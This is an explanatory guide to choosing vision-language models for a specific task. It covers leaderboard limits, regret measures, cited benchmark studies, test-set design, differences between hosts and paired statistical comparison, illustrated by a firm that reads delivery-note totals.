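The greater risk is that the newest models are missing. OpenCompass's page marks the OpenVLM Leaderboard as "Running", but that is the status of the web application and doesn't show when the results were updated. Duan and colleagues' published top ten dates from 17 September 2025, so it includes no models released in 2026. Even their private-test results, from February 2026, predate Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4.

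The wholesale firm can't assume that a table is up to date. To check, it can look for a recent model that it knows accepts images. If that model is absent, the table may still help it compare two older candidates, but it can't show which current model is best.

Fixed tests can also become too easy. Stanford HAI reports that the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be hard for AI, and that tests meant to last for years now become saturated within months. Once most leading models score near the maximum, the ranking may stop changing because the test can no longer distinguish between them.

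### Choosing a model while the table changes

The wholesale firm might need four months to test its candidates, connect the chosen model to its accounting program and train the clerks. At the rate in Arena's changelog, about 21 new entries will join the vision table in that time, or about 32 if the log is as incomplete as it was last winter. By the time the firm launches, its model will probably no longer be near the top.

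Changes in the rankings matter less than they seem to, because the model will still read delivery notes as well as it did in the firm's tests, provided that its maker hasn't changed it. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the best vision score rose 40 points from Gemini 2.5 Pro's level. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 56 of 100 decided battles. Voters saw a real improvement, but it may make little difference on the notes, and replacing a working model costs money.

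A sensible plan is to draw up the shortlist from a current table, check it again just before the final test, and add a new model only if it is clearly ahead or much cheaper. After that, the firm should stop following the weekly changes. It will still need a schedule for retesting, and it can save trouble by connecting the model so that it is easy to replace later.

### What to record with a rank

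A rank is hard to check later unless the person citing it records what it refers to:

- **Date:** the date on the table, which may be earlier than the day someone read it.
- **Table and category:** on 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1527 on Arena (2026)'s overall text table, 7 points ahead of second place. In the software and IT category of the same table, Arena (2026) gave it 1549, only one point ahead.
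- **Exact model version:** "GPT-5.2 Chat" is less useful than "gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210", which identifies the version that visitors tested.
- **Effort setting:** this controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Arena added Muse Spark 1.3 to the vision table at "max" in September and at "xHigh" in October, as separate entries. A firm that runs a model at a lower setting to save money shouldn't expect the results of the higher one.

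The record should also include the score, its margin of error, the number of votes and whether the table used style control. For the leader in March, a useful note would read: "Vision Arena, overall, 13 March 2026: gemini-3-pro, 1288 ± 8, rank 1 (spread 1 to 4), 13,037 votes."

If an old report gives only a rank and a date, the missing details may be recoverable from Arena's public dataset, which contains the history of its published tables with a publication date and category for each entry. The firm could also use the dataset to see how long earlier leaders of the vision table kept first place before deciding how much weight to give a current lead.

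## How well a leaderboard rank predicts results on a target task

A leaderboard rank is based on other people's images and questions. Researchers have measured how much accuracy a buyer loses by relying on such results. In the most thorough of these studies, choosing the top model on one general benchmark reduced accuracy by about 7 percentage points on average. The loss was close to zero on a third of the tasks and almost 50 points on one.

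### Regret

Regret is the accuracy of the best available model on the target task minus the accuracy of the model chosen:

$$\text{regret}_t(m) = a_t(m_t^*) - a_t(m)$$

Here *a* is accuracy on task *t*, *m* is the chosen model and *m\** is the best candidate for that task. A regret of zero means that no other candidate would have done better.

Suppose a leaderboard ranks three models in the order B, A, C, and the wholesale firm tests them on two tasks:

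| Model | Leaderboard rank | Totals read correctly | Signatures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 84% | 97.9% |
| A | 2 | 96% | 98.2% |
| C | 3 | 82% | 98.5% |

For the totals, the leaderboard order has only two adjacent models swapped. The rank correlation is 0.5, the highest value below 1 that is possible with three models, but a firm that picks the top-ranked model gets a score 12 points below the best model's. For the signatures, the leaderboard order is exactly reversed and the correlation is −1, but the top-ranked model scores only 0.6 points below the best.

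The longer the list, the less a serious mistake at the top lowers the rank correlation. If a ranking of 43 models is perfect except that the top two have swapped places, the correlation is 0.9998, whether the buyer ends up with a model that scores 12 points below the best one or a tenth of a point below it.

### Picking one of 43 models

Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, measured regret for matching models, which pick the best caption for an image but don't generate text. They used 43 models and 23 datasets, and an earlier project had published every model's accuracy on each dataset. The datasets include car models, pet breeds, traffic signs, satellite images, retina scans, handwritten digits and pictures of objects to count.

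Twenty-two of the datasets each served once as the target task. Each selection method could use a description of the target, its class names and the models' accuracies on the other datasets, but no images or results from the target. A buyer who has read the leaderboards but hasn't tested any models is in much the same position.

| How the model is chosen | Mean regret, 22 tasks | Mean regret without the retina scans |
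|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy on ImageNet | 7.23 | 5.20 |
| Best average rank on the other tasks | 7.35 | 5.65 |
| ModelGPT | 7.11 | 5.08 |
| SWAB | 7.39 | 5.40 |
| Highest average accuracy on the other tasks | 5.83 | 5.13 |
| Average weighted towards similar tasks | **4.66** | **4.78** |
| Best single model for all tasks, chosen with hindsight | 5.52 | 4.81 |

ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, is the closest thing to a general leaderboard for these models. ModelGPT and SWAB are earlier methods that train a program to predict how the models will rank on the target task.

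The ImageNet leader was an excellent choice for tasks that resemble ImageNet. It lost half a point or less on eight of them, including cars, flowers and pets. It lost more than 10 points on six other tasks. Three of these involve reading characters (handwritten digits, house numbers, and sentences shown as images). The other three are counting objects, judging distances in road scenes, and grading retina scans, where it lost 49.8 points. Matching models read text poorly, so the exact losses are weak evidence about performance on delivery notes, but a general photo benchmark was clearly a poor predictor of reading performance.

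Regret can also be small when the chosen model is one of the weakest candidates. On a task with computer-generated scenes, the ImageNet leader scored only 9.1 points below the best model, but this was 98.5% of the gap between the best and weakest models, excluding unusually weak ones. Kwon and colleagues therefore also report regret as a share of that gap. By this measure, average regret was 24.7% when choosing by ImageNet and 17.8% with the weighted method.

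The last row of the table shows the best fixed model, the one with the highest average accuracy on the 22 targets when every result is already known. On average, it scores 5.52 points below the best model for each task, because different tasks have different winners. Using the top model from any single leaderboard for all 22 tasks could not have done better.

Choosing by average accuracy came close to that limit, picking the best fixed model for 21 of the 22 targets. Average rank did worse, perhaps because ranks ignore how far apart the models are. Most of average accuracy's advantage comes from the retina scans, which weakens the case for sorting the OpenVLM Leaderboard by average score instead of average rank. Without the scans, average accuracy beats average rank by half a point and ImageNet by less than a tenth of a point.

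### Weighting the results towards similar tasks

The method with the lowest regret gives more weight to tasks that resemble the target. It works from text alone:

1. A language model reads the descriptions and class names of all the tasks and draws up seven families of images, such as medical images, satellite images, and documents or characters. It then assigns each task to a family. Two tasks get a domain score of 1 if they share a family and 0 if they don't.
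2. A text encoder turns each class name into a vector. For every class in one task, the program finds the most similar class in the other task, then does the same in the opposite direction and averages the results. Handwritten digits and house numbers score highly because both have the classes 0 to 9.
3. The program compares how fine the distinctions are. It takes the median distance between class names within each task, which is small for a list of car models and larger for a list of unrelated objects. The closer the two medians, the higher the score. The program skips this step if the target's labels are counts, levels or symbols.
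4. The average of these scores is the similarity *S* between a source task *s* and the target.
5. Each source task gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

$$w(s) = \frac{e^{S(s)/\lambda}}{\sum_u e^{S(u)/\lambda}}$$

6. The program picks the model with the lowest weighted average regret on the source tasks.

The setting λ controls how strongly the weights favour similar tasks. Suppose two source tasks have similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the target. If λ is 0.7, the more similar task gets 64% of the weight, and if λ is 0.1, it gets 98%. Suppose also that model X has a regret of 2 points on the more similar task and 20 on the other, while model Y has 6 and 0. A plain average favours Y, whose mean regret is 3 points, compared with 11 for X. With λ at 0.1, the weighted regrets are about 2.3 for X and 5.9 for Y, so the program picks X. Kwon and colleagues choose λ by treating each source task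 as a practice target, without using results from the real target.

The method worked best on the retina scans. It gave more than 99.99% of the weight to the tissue samples, the only other medical dataset. The model it chose had a regret of 2.2 points, compared with 20.6 for the best fixed model. When Kwon and colleagues removed the tissue samples, the method's regret rose to 20.6.

For house numbers, however, weighting the tasks led to a worse choice. The plain average over all tasks picked the best model, while the weighted average picked one that scored 17.5 points lower. Nearly all the weight went to the two other tasks with characters, probably most of it to handwritten digits. Photographs of house numbers and scans of handwritten digits have the same labels but look very different. A firm that uses results on clean scans to choose a model for reading creased delivery notes may make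 a similar mistake.

The method's lead is also fragile. Leaving out any one of the three scores raises the mean regret above the plain average's 5.83, and replacing the median distance in step 3 with the mean raises it to 7.74. Kwon and colleagues say they fixed the design before they evaluated it, and other text encoders gave similar results (4.83 and 4.88). But without the retina scans, the method does only about as well as the best fixed model, although it uses no target results and choosing that model required all of them.

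### Leaks and misleading measures

Kwon and colleagues found that earlier tests of ModelGPT and SWAB leaked information about the target task into the prediction. Both methods choose features by checking how well they work on a set of tasks, and that set included the target. ImageNet accuracy was also one of the features, so when ImageNet was the target, the input included the answer.

To fix these leaks, the team chose features from the source tasks only and stopped using ImageNet as a target. The two methods' scores on the usual ranking measures fell by 14.3% on average.

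Those measures were poor guides to regret. One is the share of the true top five models that a method includes in its own top five, and the other is whether the method puts those models in the correct order. On traffic signs, SWAB found three of the top five and ordered them perfectly, but its first choice was 8.7 points below the best model. The weighted method found only one of the top five, but it was the best model and the method ranked it first.

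For each target, the team compared six selection methods in pairs. In 25.7% of the comparisons without a tie, the method with the better top-five share chose the worse model, which was worse by 3.3 points on average. With the measure of order, this happened in 43.1% of comparisons without a tie, not much better than chance, and the average difference was 2.5 points. SWAB had the best average on both ranking measures but the highest mean regret of the six methods. Buyers have the same reason to be careful with a benchmark whose publisher advertises a high correlation with another ranking.

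### From matching models to models that answer

The definition of regret applies to any kind of model, and so does the point that one ranking can't suit every task. The 7-point figure doesn't generalize, because it depends on Kwon and colleagues' candidate models, which range from small early versions of CLIP to much larger models.

In *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026) tested how well 15 text-generating models recognize flowers, pets, food and ImageNet classes, using questions with five answer options. They compared the results with each model's average on eight general benchmarks from VLMEvalKit. CogVLM-Chat and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-13B both averaged about 48% on the general benchmarks but scored 77.3% and 58.1% on the recognition test, so a buyer relying on the general average could have chosen the model that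 scored 19 points lower on recognition.

A matching model's score also poorly predicts the score of an answering model built around it. Molmo scores 68.4% on the recognition test, while its CLIP encoder alone scores 86.7%. The best answering model, from the Qwen2-VL family, scores 4.6 points lower than its own encoder.

To find out why general and recognition scores diverge, Ghosh and colleagues retrained a LLaVA model with different parts. A better language model raised both scores by about 7.5 points. A better image encoder raised the recognition score by 4.5 points but the general score by only 1.2, provided that training included a stage for connecting the encoder to the language model. General benchmarks therefore seem to measure mainly the language model, which helps with every task. A high rank thus has some value for almost any task, but it may not reflect differences in how well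 models recognize what is in an image.

### Documents

*Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the wholesale firm's problem. It tested 45 downloadable models on 23,146 examples in five European languages. The examples were divided into 13 tasks, such as copying out text, extracting names, answering questions about tables and translating pages.

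Gabburo and colleagues found that models good at one document task were usually good at the others, with an average correlation of 0.66 between tasks. When they held each model's overall quality constant, the correlation fell to 0.09. Once a model's overall rank is known, its result on one document task therefore adds little to a prediction of its result on another, and its relative strengths and weaknesses are hard to predict.

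The overall leader was Qwen3.6 27B, with an average of 69.0. Its regret on each task follows from the published scores, which list the best model of each family:

| Task | Qwen3.6 27B | Best listed score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converting a page to structured text | 88.5 | 88.5 | 0 |
| Extracting names and other entities | 52.3 | 53.5 | 1.2 |
| Copying out the text | 80.6 | 82.2 | 1.6 |
| Answering questions about the text | 64.4 | 68.1 | 3.7 |
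| Answering questions about tables | 70.7 | 76.3 | 5.6 |
| Summarising under a set condition, such as length | 78.6 | 91.4 | 12.8 |

Over all 13 tasks, the average regret is 2.7 points. Qwen3.6 would still lead the other listed models if any one task were left out of the average, so the result doesn't depend on having seen the target's scores. The general ranking predicted results fairly well here. On entity extraction, probably the nearest of these tasks to finding a total, the regret from choosing the leader was about one point.

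However, the ranking may overstate how good Qwen models are. A Qwen model wrote most of the questions and reference answers, and Qwen models held nine of the top ten places. At equal size, they scored 8.7 points higher than models from other families on tasks scored by comparing a reply with a reference answer, but only 2.7 points higher on the two tasks where the score doesn't depend on matching the reference answer's wording. Some of the leader's advantage therefore probably comes from writing in a style similar to the reference answers.

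Specialised models were the riskiest choice. Nanonets-OCR-s, a small model built for reading documents, ranked second in transcription with a score of 81.8, but scored only 19.7 on entity extraction. Another, dots.ocr, scored 75.6 on transcription but 0.3 on extraction, because it answered every request with a description of the page layout. A firm that shortlisted models by transcription score and then asked one for just the total could get a whole page of text back.

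### Medicine, inspection and other fields

*VT-Bench* (Jia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general models on two sets of questions. One set combines everyday text, tables and pictures, while the other requires a model to search hospital records and interpret chest X-rays. Google's Gemini 3 Flash led both, with 70.9% on the everyday set and 27.5% on the medical set, so a hospital that chose the general leader would also have had the best of the eight models on the medical questions. The rank correlation between the two sets, calculated from the published scores, is 0.62.

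If the hospital had to run the model on its own machines, it could choose only from the six downloadable models, and among these the correlation drops to 0.09. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking led the six on the everyday questions but scored only 7.3% on the hospital ones, 15 points behind InternVL3-8B. Most of the gap came from the first stage, in which the model has to write a database query to find the right records, a skill that a general score could hardly reflect. When Jia and colleagues supplied the records, GLM scored 38.5%, 6 points below the best of the six.

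Choosing a model trained for medicine doesn't remove the uncertainty. In *MedBenchAgent* (2026), medical models beat general ones by 6.2 points on overall accuracy but trailed by 2.5 points on another measure. The top three of the ten models in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) were general ones, led by the small Qwen3VL 8B with 72.9%. *PathVLM-Eval* (Gilal, Zegour and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 60 downloadable models on questions about tissue samples. Large general models led there, with Qwen2-VL-72B at 64.0% and two InternVL2.5 models just behind. Bigger models mostly beat smaller ones of the same family, as they do on general leaderboards.

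Doctors' votes can rank models in yet another order. *MedArena* (2026), an arena for clinicians, put Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking above the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it had only 1,571 votes on 12 models, or about 260 per model, and the rough formula for arena scores gives a margin of error of around 40 points either way.

In industrial inspection, a model may have to tell good parts from faulty ones and describe the fault. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports that JUDO, a specialised model, scored 20 points higher than the general model it was trained from at describing defects, but 6 points lower at deciding whether a part was faulty (64.5% against 70.5%). A factory that chose JUDO for its descriptions would let more bad parts through or reject more good ones.

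*Claw-Eval* (2026) includes a test of agents on 101 tasks with video, documents or code, and counts a task as passed only if the model succeeds in all three attempts. GPT-5.4 led both overall and on documents. It trailed the best model by 3.9 points on video (two of 52 tasks) and 3.7 points on code (one of 27), and gaps that small could easily be chance. The document result is weaker evidence for the overall ranking than it seems, because the document tasks contributed to GPT-5.4's overall lead. On video and code alone, two Claude models each passed one more task than GPT-5.4, but a buyer who chose one of them on that basis would have passed two or three fewer of the 22 document tasks than with GPT-5.4.

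The disagreement is larger in *MarrBench* (2026), which tests ten recent models on 54 classic computer-vision tasks. Three different models rank first in at least one family of tasks. The average Kendall correlation between the families' rankings is 0.30, which means that two families put a pair of models in the same order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Evidence from text benchmarks

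Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested the same idea without images. Commonsense benchmarks are supposed to show whether a model understands everyday situations, so a model that does well on them should also do well on tasks that need this understanding. They ran 23 downloadable models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on four well-known commonsense benchmarks, a revised version of each, and eight tasks that were more realistic, including recognising sarcasm, indirect requests and false beliefs.

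The average model's rank changed by about six places between a benchmark and a task when the researchers ranked by accuracy, and by six to seven when they used a measure that gives each possible answer equal weight. Shuffling 23 models at random would move each one by 7.7 places on average. The top three on a benchmark and the top three on a task overlapped a little more than chance would predict, but they typically shared one model at most.

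The individual correlations behind these averages vary widely. WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the task on false beliefs. Several benchmarks also predicted results on a task about physical events well. For implied meaning, some correlations were negative, so models that ranked higher on those benchmarks tended to do worse.

Repairing the benchmarks didn't make them better predictors of results on the target task. Most revised versions ranked the models in much the same order as the originals, and the reworded version of WinoGrande had a correlation of only 0.35 with the false-belief task. Removing bad questions makes a score a more reliable measure of what the benchmark tests, but it doesn't make the benchmark more similar to the buyer's task.

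The study probably understates somewhat how well the benchmarks predict results. One task had only 31 questions and another 60, and random error in such small tests lowers correlations. Gevers and Daelemans also scored each model by the probability it gave to each option, instead of by its written answers.

School and university subjects show a similar range. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) compares a general ranking of language models with rankings for single subjects. The correlation is 0.91 for high school physics but 0.44 for college mathematics, even though the two subjects are closely related.

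### Different images, questions and costs

Harder images change the ranking, and so cause regret, only when some models lose more points than others. If creased paper lowered every model's score by 10 points, the best model would still be the best. In the study by Gabburo and colleagues, spreading the text over several pages lowered transcription scores by 15.3 points on average, but four of the 45 models lost nothing. German was the weakest language for 42 of the 45, so using it mostly made the test harder for all models.

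Changing the questions can reorder models even if the images stay the same. *MMBU* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, includes new questions about images from an older one, and some models gained much more than others. In *SenseBench* (2026), which covers the quality of satellite and aerial images, Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.4 by almost 19 points on "whether" questions and 20 on "what" questions, but by 1.4 on "how" questions.

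*RobustMAD* (2026) criticises a leading inspection benchmark for a related reason. It offers multiple-choice answers, while a factory worker would ask an open question.

A model's rank also depends on the labels used to score it. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares rankings of the same models under different sets of labels, some based on the X-ray images and others on the radiologists' written reports. For one lung condition, the correlation between two such rankings was about 0.80 across all models, but only about 0.21 among vision-language models that researchers had trained further for this work. The choice of labels made little difference when comparing a strong model with a weak one, but it largely determined the order of similar models.

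Even a perfect ranking by accuracy can put the wrong model first if some errors cost more than others. Suppose that out of 1,000 delivery notes, model A reads the total correctly on 960, declines 5 and gets 35 wrong, while model B reads 940 correctly, declines 50 and gets 10 wrong. If each declined note costs €0.50 of a clerk's time and each wrong total costs €20, A's failures cost €702.50 and B's cost €225. Choosing A for its 2-point lead in accuracy therefore has a regret of €477.50.

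*VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark on help for blind and partially sighted people, points out that errors are especially harmful when users can't check the answer. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a blind person who asks whether a mushroom is safe to eat, where a confident wrong answer could be fatal.

### A different configuration

The model a firm runs may also differ from the one on the leaderboard in ways its name doesn't reveal, such as its effort setting. Gabburo and colleagues ran Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort, and it came seventh overall. It might rank higher at high effort, but more reasoning doesn't always help. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored zero on the hospital questions and 39.2% on the everyday questions, where the ordinary version scored 53.0%.

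Evaluations also differ in image size. Gabburo and colleagues shrank every page to at most 2.36 million pixels, which would leave a 12-megapixel photo of a delivery note with a fifth of its pixels. VLMEvalKit's settings for Qwen models would keep the same photo at full size.

Compressing the model itself may matter less. Many firms save memory by running copies that store each parameter in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Gilal and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL-7B scored 55.4% at full precision, 55.6% with 8 bits and 56.2% with 4. However, they tested this on one model with multiple-choice questions, and compression may do more harm on tasks such as reading a faint digit.

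The evaluation software had a far larger effect in the same study. On 281 questions about images from medical papers, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B scored 47.3% in VLMEvalKit and 6.4% in LMMs-Eval. The lower score is far below what guessing would produce, which suggests that LMMs-Eval failed to prompt the model properly or to recognise its answers. Whoever connects the chosen model to the firm's accounting program could make the same mistake.

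The company that hosts a model can set its own limits on image size, reply length and reasoning effort, and may use a compressed copy of the model without saying so. Gabburo and colleagues used Gemini through an outside provider, which marked 2.1% of the replies as incomplete even though their text was usable. Software that discarded those replies would have turned them into failures.

Safety filters can rule out a model for a target task. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark of life-science images, could not evaluate Claude Fable 5 because the model's safety filters blocked most of the requests. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for first place with 26.5%. A laboratory that had chosen Claude Fable 5 for its rank on a general leaderboard would have needed a different model for this work.

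## Testing candidate models on the target task

Leaderboards can narrow the wholesale firm's dozen candidates to about six, but to choose among those, the firm has to test them on its own delivery notes. This might take a week, most of it spent collecting photographs and recording the right answers.

### Making a shortlist

The firm should first rule out models it couldn't use however accurate they were. Delivery notes show customers' names, addresses and signatures, so the firm may have to reject any provider that stores images or trains on them. A downloadable model avoids that problem, but its licence has to allow commercial use and the firm needs a machine that can run it. Slow, high-effort settings are acceptable if the notes can wait overnight, but not if the driver needs the total while still at the customer's door.

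Price may matter less than the firm expects. At 50,000 notes a year, a model priced at €0.02 per note costs €900 more than one priced at €0.002, which is the same as the cost of 45 wrong totals at €20 each.

Suppose nine models remain. Their most relevant public results are on documents, such as those from Document Arena, the extraction column of OCRBench v2 and the entity-extraction scores of Gabburo and colleagues. Results on tasks similar to the target task generally deserve more weight, though Kwon and colleagues found exceptions.

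The firm should then compare each model with the best one it can actually use, which may not be the leader of the table. If that model has an Arena score of 1260 ± 10 and another has 1246 ± 12, the margin on the difference is about 16 points, so the 14-point gap is too small to justify dropping the second model. This cutoff is a little strict, because the margin accounts only for the limited number of votes and not for the difference between arena questions and delivery notes. The firm might also keep one much cheaper model and any promising new model not yet in the table.

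Adding another model to the shortlist costs little because every candidate can be tested on the same labelled photographs. At €0.02 per photograph, running a model on 1,000 of them costs €20.

### Building the test set

The photographs should be a random sample of those the drivers took over several months and on every route. If a clerk picks them by hand, the creased and blurred ones will probably be missing. Any that the office threw away and asked the driver to retake will probably be missing too, unless the firm looks for them.

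Random sampling yields few examples of rare problems. If 5% of notes have a total that somebody crossed out and corrected, a sample of 1,000 contains about 50. The firm can add more of these, but then it has to weight the results by how common each kind of note is. Suppose it tests two models on 800 ordinary notes and 200 corrected ones:

| | Ordinary notes | Corrected notes | Plain average over the 1,000 | Weighted 95% to 5% |
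|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 98% | 70% | 92.4% | **96.6%** |
| Model Y | 96% | 84% | **93.6%** | 95.4% |

Without the weights, the firm would choose the model that makes more mistakes on its real mix of notes.

The firm learns less from 50 similar photographs, such as those from one driver with a scratched lens, than from 50 taken by different drivers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* handles a similar problem, several wordings of one question, by resampling whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. The firm could likewise resample by driver, keeping each driver's photographs together.

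Two people should then type in each total without seeing the other's answer or any model's. At 20 seconds per note, 1,000 notes take them about 11 hours combined. If each makes a mistake on 1% of notes, they will disagree on about 20, which a third person can settle. The totals already in the firm's accounts are a poor substitute because they include the clerks' past mistakes.

The labellers need written rules for difficult cases. For example, a handwritten correction might override the printed total, and "unreadable" might be the right answer when neither labeller can read the figure.

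For totals, the share of notes on which the labellers agree is a good enough measure, because two people rarely type the same amount by chance. For a yes-or-no question it can mislead. If 95% of notes have a signature, two people who each answer "signed" on a random 95% of them will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement of 97% on signatures gives a kappa of only 0.68, so the labellers disagree on a sizeable share of the notes that are hard to judge.

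The firm has to send the photographs to any provider it tests, but it can withhold the correct answers. It should set aside about 100 photographs for adjusting prompts and settings, and leave them out of the final scores.

### Fixing the configuration

The firm should test each model with the prompt, image size, effort setting, reply format and host it would use in deployment. It should also spend about the same amount of time adjusting the prompt for each candidate. Otherwise, the results may partly reflect which model the firm's programmer knows best.

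The right image size depends on the smallest detail that matters for the task. In the drone study *Efficient Onboard Vision-Language Inference in UAV-Enabled Low-Altitude Economy Networks via LLM-Enhanced Optimization* (2025), raising the resolution from 384p to 1536p increased accuracy from 59.6% to 68.0% but roughly halved the model's speed. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found no gain in accuracy from higher resolution on 30 artificial images, each with one large digit and a coloured shape. A Qwen model was always right at all four resolutions tested, although the prompt was 4.8 times as long at the highest as at the lowest. The paper recommends finding the lowest resolution that keeps the necessary detail in representative images. The firm's test images should include notes with faint digits.

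### The same model from different hosts

Several companies may offer the same downloadable model, each with its own software and settings. Moonshot traced many complaints about low scores for its Kimi models to wrong settings for the randomness of the replies. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* also reports "widespread" differences between Moonshot's own service and other hosts. Moonshot sells access to these models, so it has an interest in this finding, but it has published its checks for anyone to run. One of them, OCRBench, takes about five minutes, and Moonshot's own service scores 91.0 on it. A firm that rents the model elsewhere and gets 80 should suspect the host before the model.

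*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured hosts of downloadable language models in the last quarter of 2025. Prices for popular models were mostly close to the official prices, but speed, maximum input length and error handling varied much more, and speed also changed over time. Some hosts returned a success code and then sent an empty reply or an error message. An accounting program that relied on the code might record a blank total. The study didn't measure accuracy, and several of its authors work for the service that collected the data.

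A firm may not receive the model it ordered. *KBF* (2026) describes an audit of eleven platforms that resell access to models. Of the 42 endpoints audited (each a connection to one model on one platform), 12 did not behave like the advertised model. Ten of the 12 were supposed to be Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two most expensive proprietary models in the audit.

A difference in behaviour doesn't always mean lower quality. *DiFR* (2025) compares five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 prompts and finds substantial differences from the reference version, but treats them only as evidence of a different configuration. Knowing the configuration may not be enough to judge quality either. Willison observes that even a host's stated precision isn't necessarily enough to predict how well a model will perform.

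Such checks can be cheap. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes an audit of 104 endpoints that used questions with one-word answers and cost $7.20 in total. Prices for the same model differed by up to thirty times between hosts, so buyers have a strong incentive to try the cheap ones. The firm should treat the same model from two hosts as two candidates and test both on the delivery notes.

### Comparing two models on the same photographs

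Photographs that both models read correctly, or both misread, say nothing about which is better. Suppose that only model A is right on *b* of *n* photographs and only model B is right on *c*. A's lead and its 95% margin of error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{margin} = \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose models A and B are both right on 91% of the notes, only A is right on 5%, only B on 2%, and neither on the remaining 2%. A's accuracy is then 96% and B's is 93%.

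| Photographs | Only A right | Only B right | A's lead, in points | Margin if the firm ignores the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 6 | 3.0 ± 3.0 | ± 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 3.0 ± 1.6 | ± 2.0 |

The gain from pairing is modest here because the models make mostly different mistakes, but it can be much larger. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares language models before and after extra training, reports paired standard errors between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is a general introduction to these calculations.

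With 300 photographs, the interval only just excludes zero, and even that is too optimistic. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which *Position*, a paper on small test sets, says usually greatly understates uncertainty. The statistics library in *evalci* (2026) therefore switches to an exact version of McNemar's test when the models differ on fewer than 25 items. Under this test, a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 15 to 6 in 7.8% of cases, which is above the usual 5% threshold. For 50 to 20, the figure is less than 0.1%.

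To plan the test, the firm needs to decide how small a lead it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true lead *d*, the number of photographs is roughly

$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_b+p_c-d^2}{d^2}$$

where *p*_b and *p*_c are the shares on which only one model is right. If these add up to 7%, the firm needs:

| True lead | Photographs |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 |
| 3 points | 600 |
| 2 points | 1,400 |
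| 1 point | 5,500 |

A one-point lead is rarely worth pursuing. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns that a common shortcut for calculating how many test items are needed gives only half the necessary number when two models perform similarly.

A test can easily be too small to support the decision it was built for. The software company Basedash wanted to know whether it could switch to a model that cost 70% less. The cheaper model scored 55.9% on Basedash's own benchmark and the current one scored 63.1%, but the company then worked out that the benchmark could detect only differences of about 10 points.

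A model may also answer differently each time it sees the same photograph. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that this variation often adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest detectable gap between models was about 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Answers probably vary less when a model reads a printed total than when it writes code, so the firm could run one model twice before paying to repeat the test on all of them.

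### The best of several candidates

The highest score in a test of many models is probably too high, for the same reason that the top-scoring of a company's private arena variants tends to look better than it is. If twelve models were all 95% accurate and made independent errors, the highest score on 300 photographs would average about 97%, which is 2 points too high.

In practice the excess is usually smaller, because the scores of models tested on the same items tend to be too high or too low together. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the excess for programs that automatically build classifiers from tables of data. Over 58 datasets, choosing by the test score inflated the result by 0.11 points with two candidates and 0.27 with 80. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the choice between treatments in experiments, finds that the bias is largest when samples are small and the options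 are nearly tied, as the firm's are likely to be.

Choosing among near-equal models does little harm, but the winner's inflated score may lead the firm to plan for 30 errors per thousand notes and get 50. To avoid this, the firm can use some of the photographs to pick the winner and the rest, which it hasn't looked at, to measure it. With 1,000 photographs, it could compare all six models on 600 and run the best two on the other 400. The second score is less precise, about ± 2 points at 96% accuracy, but it isn't inflated by the selection. If the firm dislikes the second result and adjusts the prompt, it needs new photographs for the next measurement.

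### Choosing with few labels

A firm that can't afford to label 1,000 notes can start with those on which the models disagree. With two models, labelling only these gives the same lead and margin as labelling all 1,000, because a photograph for which A and B give the same total adds to neither *b* nor *c*, whatever the right answer is. In the example above, the firm would label the 70 photographs on which only one model was right, plus at most 20 on which both were wrong in different ways.

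Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, extend this idea to any number of models. Their method, Select-LLM, begins by giving every model the same probability of being the best. It then selects the item *q* with the lowest value of

$$\sum_j \sum_k P_j\,P_k\,s\big(f_j(q), f_k(q)\big)$$

where *P* is a model's current probability of being the best, *f* is its answer, and *s* is the similarity of two answers, from 0 to 1. After a person labels the item, the method raises the probabilities of models whose answers were close to the label.

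Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and C has 10%, and similarity is 1 for identical totals and 0 otherwise. A photograph on which only C differs gets a value of 0.82. One on which A and B differ and C agrees with A gets 0.505, so the method selects it for labeling first instead of using a label on a model that has almost been ruled out.

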